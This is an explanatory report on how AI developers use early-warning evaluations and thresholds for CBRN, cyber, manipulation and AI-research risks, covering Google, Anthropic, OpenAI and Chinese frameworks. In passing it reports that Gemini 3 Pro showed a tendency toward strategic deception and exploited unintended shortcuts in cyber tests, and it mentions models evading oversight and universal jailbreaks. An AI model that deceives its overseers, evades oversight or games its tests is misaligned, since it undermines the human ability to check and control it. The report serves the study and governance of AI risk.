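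Before a large training run, a developer can get early warning by testing its previous models and some smaller experimental ones. It can see how the scores change with size, forecast the planned model's results, and test again at intervals during training. The tests need a wide range of difficulty, because a test that every model fails until one suddenly passes gives no warning. If the results are alarming, the developer can delay or pause the run, change the training method, or train a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues also advised companies to have other projects ready for computers left idle by a pause, and not to promise customers a model by a fixed date. This is sound advice, since a company that can't afford to pause will find reasons to dismiss the warning.

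### What an alert requires

Google turned the proposal into a policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model became dangerous. The current version, 3.1 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), was published in April and was still the newest in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026).

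Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels and has set five. To set one, its analysts identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and define the smallest set of abilities the model would need. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights.

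| Critical level | What the model does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result | 2+ |
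| AI research acceleration | Has been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

Version 3.1 also added two "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons. The other covers a model that understands its own situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control.

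An alert threshold is set slightly below a critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google must assess how close the model is to the critical level and analyse the risk, with outside experts if needed. It must then draw up a response plan, which in most cases will consist mainly of safeguards. An alert doesn't oblige Google to stop training, hold back the model or inform a government. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far off, the plan may just be to move the alert threshold. Outsiders would need to know Google's reasons to judge that decision.

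Google's duties are heavier once a model reaches the critical level itself. Before releasing the model outside the company, Google must write a safety case, and an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse risks, these requirements don't apply to internal use or further development. The reviewers may also conclude that a release adds little danger if another company already offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards. So although Google measures a model's abilities against a world without generative AI, it can judge the release against models already on the market, which allows the "risk creep" described earlier.

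A model reaches the acceleration level only after it has sped up AI progress, so Google can't confirm the danger until it has arrived. Google therefore has to make any preparations when the early warning alert is triggered.

### Which Gemini models reached an alert

Four of Google's Gemini models reached at least one alert threshold between early 2025 and February 2026. Google concluded that none of them had reached a critical level.

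| Model | Cyber alert | CBRN alert | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Reached | Not reached | Added safeguards, tested more often |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Reached | Reached; critical level not ruled out at first | Released it with extra CBRN safeguards |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Reached | Not reached, under revised criteria | Kept safeguards in both areas |
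| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Reached | Not reached | Did additional cyber tests, kept safeguards |

The public learned of the first alert late because Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that normally accompanies a new model. People were using the model before outsiders had any results to check. Critics told Fortune (2025) that launching without the report broke the company's public commitments.

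Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company uses cyber tests to judge how dangerous a model is. Its analysts studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what each phase had cost, and the analysts estimated how much of it AI could automate. A model that automates the expensive phases makes such an attack affordable to more people.

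Google then tests the skills those phases require on a benchmark of 50 challenges, 12 of them hard enough for an experienced professional. The model gets 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success counts as solving it. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It used unintended shortcuts on two of those, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts.

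A score of 11 out of 12 leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each a complete attack with several stages. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them, which Google took as confirmation that the model was below the critical level. The strength of that confirmation depends on the number of attempts. By the earlier calculation for failed tests, ten failures at a challenge are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and 200 failures with a rate as high as 1.5%. A score for complete attacks also doesn't measure partial help, which matters because a human attacker could take over where the model gets stuck.

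Google tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for long reasoning, in full because it was much more capable than earlier Gemini 2.5 models. It outscored the best previous model on every biology and chemistry benchmark that Google reported. Experts also graded its answers to open-ended questions and tried to extract dangerous help from it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model's knowledge of some scenarios was enough to reach the CBRN alert, and that Google needed more study to decide whether it had also reached the critical level. Google released the model anyway, after concluding in an internal safety case that blocking dangerous answers, monitoring and banning accounts dealt with the risk. Later analysis put the model below the critical level.

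Google was right to act before that analysis was finished. But the alert had provided no lead time, because Google learned from the same model both that the danger might be approaching and that it might already be present. Google could release the safeguards with the model only because it was able to prepare them beforehand, and its security already met the level that the framework then required.

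Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the CBRN alert, although it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, the practical biology benchmark, and about the same on a virology troubleshooting test. The criterion had changed in September 2025, when version 3.0 of the framework replaced a definition based on a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" with one based on additional expected harm in the real world. Google DeepMind calls the new criterion better calibrated, with some justification, since correct answers in a quiz don't show that a novice could carry out the work. Even so, the company changed the criterion soon after a model had triggered the alert, and the next model did not trigger it despite doing at least as well on the biology tests. Google kept the safeguards in place, which limits the practical consequences.

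Google tests AI research ability with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take human engineers several hours. A score of 1 matches a reference solution written by a person. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average of 1.27 for that model, still below the alert threshold. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google had argued that a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress because the tasks cover only a small part of research, but this gives little reassurance about a model whose average is above the human reference.

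Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at hiding its actions and understanding its own situation. In the 2023 paper's terms, it had some of the inclination needed to cause severe harm but not enough of the ability.

All these decisions depend on specialists inside Google. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and tighter security but criticised the reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. In August 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT, citing Quartz, reported that Google was moving the 90 people who assess its models' risks out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy (*Google выводит команду по оценке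 рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). Several of them worried about their independence and their access to developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said its work, access and staffing would not change.

Google was more cautious with its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. It limited access at the end of September, gave the US government access first, and planned to collect testers' feedback before a public release, according to an AFP report carried by the Slovenian site 24ur in *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* (2026). The limited release doesn't by itself show that the model had reached a critical level.

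### How early an alert has to be

How far ahead of the danger an alert should come depends on how fast models improve, how often the company tests them and how long it needs to build safeguards. The following calculation is an illustration, not any company's rule. It uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

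Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 16 hours, safeguards take six months to build, and the company tests its best model every two months. In the worst case, a model passes the alert the day after a test. The company finds out two months later and needs six more months to prepare, so the alert has to sound eight months before the danger. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it goes through 8/*d* doublings in that time, and the alert must sit at

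16 × 2^(−8/*d*) hours

| Doubling time | Doublings in eight months | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 7.2 hours |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 hours |
| 89 days | 2.7 | 2.4 hours |

The 89-day figure is METR's estimate, from January 2026, of the doubling time since 2024.

If the company underestimates how fast models are improving, its safeguards could be late. Suppose it assumes that time horizons double every seven months and sets its alert at 7.2 hours, but the true doubling time is 89 days. Models then go from the alert to the dangerous level in about 3.3 months. Up to two of those months could pass before the next test, leaving less than six weeks for six months of work on safeguards. By the time that work is done, the best model could have a time horizon of about 48 hours.

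Under the formula, the company could also set a higher alert threshold if it tested more often or built safeguards faster. With a doubling time of four months, testing monthly instead of every two months would let it raise the threshold from 4 hours to 4.8 hours. Building the safeguards in three months instead of six would let it raise the threshold from 4 hours to 6.7 hours.

Google's stated aim for its alerts is narrower than the one in this example. Google DeepMind describes a "safety buffer", meaning that if a model stays below the alert, the company can assume that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. This buffer covers the gap between tests but not the time needed to build safeguards. In the example, with a four-month doubling time, an alert that covered only the gap would sit at 11.3 hours. In the worst case, the company would discover that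 a model had passed the alert on the same day that it reached the critical level. Such an alert works if the safeguards already exist, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some before models reach critical levels. The framework also lets Google test more often or move its alerts if progress speeds up.

The calculation also assumes smooth progress. But companies release models in steps, and one large step can take a model past both the alert threshold and the critical level at once. Google could not at first rule out that this had happened with Deep Think.

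### Predicting further ahead

An alert comes only after a model has been built, so forecasting could give a longer warning. Shevlane and colleagues recommended plotting the results of smaller models against their size and extending the line to predict the results of larger ones. They also warned that some abilities appear only at larger scales, and that on some tasks models get worse with size before they get better.

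A dangerous ability can seem to appear suddenly even when the skills behind it improve gradually. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. An evaluator who scored the individual steps would see the improvement before the sudden rise in completed tasks. This is a good reason to test single bottlenecks as well as whole attacks, as Google does in cybersecurity.

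Forecasters face a different problem when a finished model's worst behaviour is rare. A company might test a few thousand requests before release and then receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use the smaller set to estimate the worst case in the larger one. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did. This estimate is informative even when the probability is one in a million and the harmful answer never appears in testing.

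They then look only at the highest of these probabilities. Engineers use extreme value theory to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. According to the theory, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each probability to a score, plot the ten highest scores against how rare such scores are in the sample, and draw a straight line through the points. This line means that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same fraction.

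As an invented example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 requests, about 3.4 at 100,000 and 2.5 at a million. The most dangerous of a million requests would then have about a 0.3% chance of producing the harmful answer. A user who repeated that request a few hundred times would probably get the answer.

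Jones and colleagues acknowledge that chance differences in the test set can shift the forecast, because the line depends on ten points. The test requests also need to resemble real ones, but attackers search for requests unlike those in the test set. A company can use the method to forecast how a current model will behave at scale, but not what next year's model will be able to do.

Companies and governments also ask experts for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and forecasters with strong track records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Underestimating progress makes alerts late, as in the example above. Expert error could also affect Google's own risk models, in which one or two experts per case estimated the costs of an attack.

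### Yellow lines and red lines in Shanghai

Chinese researchers developed a similar two-stage scheme. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" as an early warning below the "red line" of unacceptable risk. Models under the yellow line would need only basic tests, and models over it would need stricter ones. In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, built the idea into a framework for other developers.

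According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work proceeds. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on release or further development. Restricting development is stricter than Google's rule for misuse, which allows development to continue at the critical level as long as Google considers the model's weights secure enough. One of the biological red lines is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents, and the framework prescribes the question sets LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio to test for it. Both measure knowledge, so they have the weakness Google cited when it changed its own CBRN criterion.

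The laboratory tested frontier models in seven risk areas and published the results that month as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

Google found a comparable ability in its own models and raised no alert. In its study of Gemini 3 Pro, 610 people either discussed an issue with a chatbot or read flashcards that argued a position. The chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards on most measures, and on the strongest measure the odds of a change were 3.6 times as high. Google's alert for manipulation depends on how close a model is to causing severe harm, and a shift in opinion during an experiment doesn't establish that. Shanghai's lower threshold gives an earlier warning, but a threshold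 that most models have crossed no longer helps anyone decide which of them need attention.

Concordia AI has since worked with the developer Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI) on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Early warning matters even more for open-weight models because anyone can download them, and the developer can't then withdraw the copies or add safeguards to them.

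### Dangers that nobody has listed

Google derives its critical levels from foreseeable paths to harm, so a danger that nobody foresees has no level, test or alert. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) raises this objection to rules that list forbidden outputs, because people add new rules after dangerous outputs occur. The objection applies less to capability levels, because the cyber level covers any technique that could cause severe harm, including techniques nobody has thought of. However, the list of risk areas is still finite. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2023 and added that a highly capable model might find routes to its goals that its developers had never considered.

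Google partly addresses this by also tracking its models' general ability and monitoring how people use them after release. A large jump on ordinary benchmarks triggers a full assessment, as happened with Deep Think, but it doesn't show testers where to look for risks.

The thresholds can also lag well behind dangers that experts have already described. Manipulation was on the 2023 paper's list, and Google DeepMind researchers were already building tests for it. But it was not among the four risk areas in Google's August 2025 model card, and Google DeepMind added it to the framework that September, more than two years after the paper.

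Unnoticed abilities in an existing model, like those the Naptime researchers drew out of GPT-4 Turbo, are harder to deal with. Discovering them may not set off an alert, because the model hasn't changed.

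## Anthropic's 2025 decision to add biological-weapons safeguards

Three months before Google released Deep Think, Anthropic also could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a threshold for CBRN weapons. Anthropic's policy already required it to act as though a model had passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it.

### AI Safety Levels and the CBRN-3 threshold

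Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. It groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level has a deployment standard against misuse of the model and a security standard against theft of its weights. Until that date, every Anthropic model had run under ASL-2, which involves training the model to refuse dangerous requests and securing its weights against most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that can stop criminal hackers, terrorist groups and most other non-state attackers, but not governments that target Anthropic specifically.

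The capability threshold that triggers ASL-3 for CBRN weapons is CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. A model reaches the next threshold, CBRN-4, if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

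Anthropic has to assess a model fully if it is much more capable than the last one assessed, or if six months of improvements in prompting, tools and further training have accumulated. To keep the model at ASL-2, staff must identify the most likely and most serious ways to misuse it. They must provide strong evidence that it lacks the skills those misuses require, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources can't get sufficiently useful results from it. They must also forecast how much the results could improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the evidence is good enough.

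Under Anthropic's rule, an inconclusive test triggers ASL-3, so the burden of proof is on showing that a model is safe. A company that acts only when it finds danger can release a model after the same result without adding safeguards. Anthropic had anticipated such results, warning in a footnote that for a substantial period it might be able neither to show that models were close to the threshold nor to rule it out.

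### What the tests found

Anthropic tested Opus 4 alongside a less capable new model, Claude Sonnet 4, and compared both with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had released earlier in the year under ASL-2. It used versions without safeguards where it could. It also tested several versions from different points in training and reported to decision-makers the highest score any of them achieved.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a human uplift trial, which was the test closest to the feared scenario. Participants, in groups of 8 to 10, each had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the Sonnet 4 group and 63% for the Opus 4 group, 2.53 times the control average.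 Every plan still contained at least one critical failure.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8× or less in the trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5× or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8×, but Anthropic judged it too close to that bound to rule out ASL-3. The group using Opus 4 would have reached 2.8× if its average score had been seven points higher, at 70%, and Anthropic gave that average a margin of ±13 points. The 5× bound was less useful because no model could have reached it in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4×.

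| Test | Anthropic's bound | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition planning, uplift | Acceptable at 2.8× or less | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons knowledge, answers better than experts' | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

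In the virology tasks, the model worked through several stages using software tools instead of advising a person. A score above 0.80 was meant to indicate that a model had reached the ASL-3 level, and Opus 4 did so on one of the two tasks. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also red-teamed the models for three days, questioning them as an adversary might. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, although both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

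Other tests suggested the opposite or were no longer informative. Opus 4 did no better than its predecessors on the weapons knowledge questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. It reached human level on three of the four parts of LAB-Bench, but the bound required all four. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average of 22.1% on a virology troubleshooting test, so another high score from Opus 4 added little information.

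The evidence for ruling out Sonnet 4 was weaker than the decision suggests. Its uplift was close to Sonnet 3.7's, and Deloitte's testers found the two models similar. But both of its virology scores were above the 0.50 rule-out mark, in a range where Anthropic's own scheme calls for additional evaluation. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) nevertheless states that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". Participants in the uplift trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. The control group's average had a margin of ±13 points, and if its true average was 15%, Sonnet 4's score of 42% would have been exactly 2.8 times as high.

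The results show a consistent gap between the two models, and it was reasonable to treat them differently. Still, Anthropic required less certainty to clear Sonnet 4 than its rule implies. It planned more tests but didn't expect them to change the outcome.

### What Anthropic switched on

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It called the ASL-3 decision precautionary and provisional. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said, "We want to bias towards caution," as quoted in Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*. He added that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky.

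The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started early. Sonnet 3.7 had improved somewhat on the biological proxy tasks, so after releasing it Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model whether or not test results required them. Anthropic therefore had a warning one model in advance, which Google did not have with Deep Think.

The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's answers, and block dangerous answers as Claude writes them. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

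The safeguards were meant to stop long, detailed help with a weapons project, not to block every commonly available fact. Anthropic was therefore most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a system's protections. It offered rewards to people who found them, monitored conversations after they had taken place, and aimed to strengthen the classifiers against new jailbreaks within days or weeks. The reward programme and other testing revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it knew how to fix.

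Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the model weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are such large files, the limit makes theft slow, which gives a security team a much better chance of noticing it. For example, a hypothetical one-terabyte file would take a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed.

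The new safeguards wrongly blocked some users' questions and required additional computing, which Anthropic described as moderate. Anthropic expected the wrongful blocks to affect only a narrow range of traffic. Organisations with a legitimate need, such as biology laboratories, could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts from its standard safety test with the safeguards on, every harmful answer was blocked.

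Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It did not tie that conclusion to a stated score. In September 2025, Anthropic was still applying the protections to the Opus 4 family and describing the decision as precautionary (*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025).

### OpenAI's route to the same position

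OpenAI had tried to measure the same danger a year and a half earlier. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of GPT-4 with 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. The company randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and gave the rest GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

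Participants had five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task involved a different agent so that nobody would learn a complete method. A specialist from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert confirmed the scores.

| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
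|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI had made many comparisons, and 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level should produce about one false positive even if the model makes no difference. OpenAI therefore used a stricter cutoff for each comparison. It noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only thing measured.

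OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" and also questioned whether statistical significance was the right standard. A strict cutoff protects against false alarms, but in a warning system, missing a danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. With 100 participants, the study could detect only very large effects, and OpenAI did not know how large an effect would be dangerous. Participants also lacked browsing and data-analysis tools, which might have made GPT-4 more useful. These are the reasons for requiring developers to show that a model is safe, though in 2024 OpenAI used them to call for more research, not to restrict GPT-4.

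By June 2025, OpenAI was less tentative, and said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level in biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected some successors to its o3 model to reach that level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025). OpenAI admitted that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make biological weapons. But it thought it unacceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It had already introduced early versions of those safeguards on o3, which it rated below High.

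A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. On laboratory troubleshooting questions, it scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the median of 42% for scientists with doctorates. On a virology test it did no better than earlier models. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused. They thought it could greatly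 help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. But they found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months, and thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement.

OpenAI justified the rating by pointing to the accumulation of small gains, a problem known as "risk creep". Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and several improvements that each looked minor could together raise a model to that level.

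Anthropic had better evidence for its decision than OpenAI had for its own, because Anthropic had measured what people could do with the model and had set a bound for the result. OpenAI relied on its model's test scores and on expert opinion, and was still investing in laboratory studies of novices. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial and did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 study.

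### Is "cannot rule out" a good enough reason?

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on a suspicion they could not confirm. OpenAI's Boaz Barak defended this in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). He said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat of weapons of mass destruction, recommended the approach to other developers in *Risky Business*.

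The argument for acting is that one possible mistake was much worse than the other. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic spent money on computing and inconvenienced some biologists, and could later turn the classifiers off. If the model was above the threshold and unprotected, the result could have been a pandemic. The case for security is even clearer, because a company can loosen its controls at any time but can't recover stolen weights. Acting early also gave Anthropic practice at running the safeguards before it was sure it needed them.

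The strength of this argument depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose, as an invented example, that the safeguards cost $50 million a year, and that an unprotected model above the threshold would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic costing $10 trillion. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year. If the safeguards prevented all of that loss, they would be worth their cost if the model had more than a 5% chance of being above the threshold. If they prevented half of it, the chance would have to be more than 10%. But if the added risk of a pandemic were 1 in a million a year, the expected loss would be only $10 million a year, and the safeguards would cost more than they saved even if the model were certainly above the threshold.

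A company that "cannot rule out" a risk could be facing a 1% chance or a 40% chance of it. Anthropic acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the risk was, and even about whether they could estimate it meaningfully. Because the safeguards Anthropic chose were narrow, adding them was right under a wide range of assumptions. The same reasoning would be a much weaker argument for withholding a model altogether or for keeping biology researchers from using it.

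OpenAI already went further than Anthropic in one respect, by training its models to give the general public only high-level answers, without step-by-step detail, on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. This restriction is more likely than a classifier that looks for weapons projects to affect a student with an innocent laboratory problem. OpenAI was developing a way to give vetted institutions fuller access, but a student or independent researcher may not belong to one.

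The main objection is that suspicion has no natural limit. If behavioural tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, a company can never completely rule out a danger and could justify any restriction on those grounds. Anthropic's bounds were supposed to prevent this, and Sonnet 4 was released without ASL-3 under them. However, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 even though its uplift of 2.53× was below the 2.8× bound. A margin for error is sensible in a trial this small, but the bound only limits suspicion if the company also fixes the margin in advance. Otherwise, the people deciding can treat any result they choose as "too close" to the bound.

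This discretion can also favour the company. Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards ready, so failing to rule out CBRN-3 caused it little difficulty and didn't delay the release. Failing to rule out CBRN-4 would have been a much bigger problem, because Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 safeguards would involve. Yet the evidence at that level was thinner. It included two days of questioning by one expert, and a set of creative biology questions with no clear pass mark, which Anthropic treated as weak evidence. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out mark on four of six computational biology tasks, but a substantial number of answers were above it on the other two. Anthropic attributed some of the high scores to answers that the models could look up or had already learned. Anthropic may well be right that Opus 4 was far from CBRN-4, but a company should need at least as much evidence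 to rule out a capability level when the release depends on it as when the safeguards for that level are ready.

Precautionary ratings are also harder to reverse in practice than in theory. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports that the company gave its next major model the same High rating, in almost the same words. When each new model is more capable than the last, a company has little reason to check whether its original suspicion was correct. The safeguards can then become permanent without anyone showing that they were needed. OpenAI's argument from accumulated gains makes this more likely, because it doesn't identify when a model reaches the High threshold and provides no grounds for lowering a rating.

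At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who judged the evidence worked for the company selling the model. Anthropic had an internal team criticise the test report and consulted outside experts, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. It kept some test thresholds and results secret for safety reasons, though it shared the complete assessment with its outside testers. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card, the person behind the website AI Safety Claims Analysis complains that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its High-level security controls in place, and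 adds that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside" anyway.

An outside auditor could have checked the security controls, but not whether the suspicion about the models was correct, because the necessary evidence did not exist. Anthropic's trial assessed written plans, not laboratory work. The company had also run a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, even those without Claude, which suggested that a lack of hands-on experience might hold novices back less than many experts had assumed. The pilot was too small and its procedures too simple to settle the question, and by September 2025 Anthropic was co-sponsoring a much larger study.

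## A laboratory trial of novices and Anthropic's revised policy

When Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards in 2025, public studies of novices doing laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported a much larger trial. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, and staff from several AI companies, including Anthropic, helped design and run it.

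### What the novices did

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four-fifths were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the safety classifiers. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models.

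Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together, these tasks resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The participants received no protocol and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

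The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people in the model group did so, and five in the internet group.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval where given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
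| Core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit. The difference narrowly missed the usual 5% cutoff among all participants (P = 0.059) and met it among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). However, the researchers tested four tasks separately and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Neither result would meet the 1.25% cutoff that a strict correction would require.

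The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after seeing the results. It combines all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. The researchers estimate from it that AI assistance makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and found that a larger share of the AI-assisted group got through each of 21 steps. AI assistance seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further, though few finished.

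### What the null result can exclude

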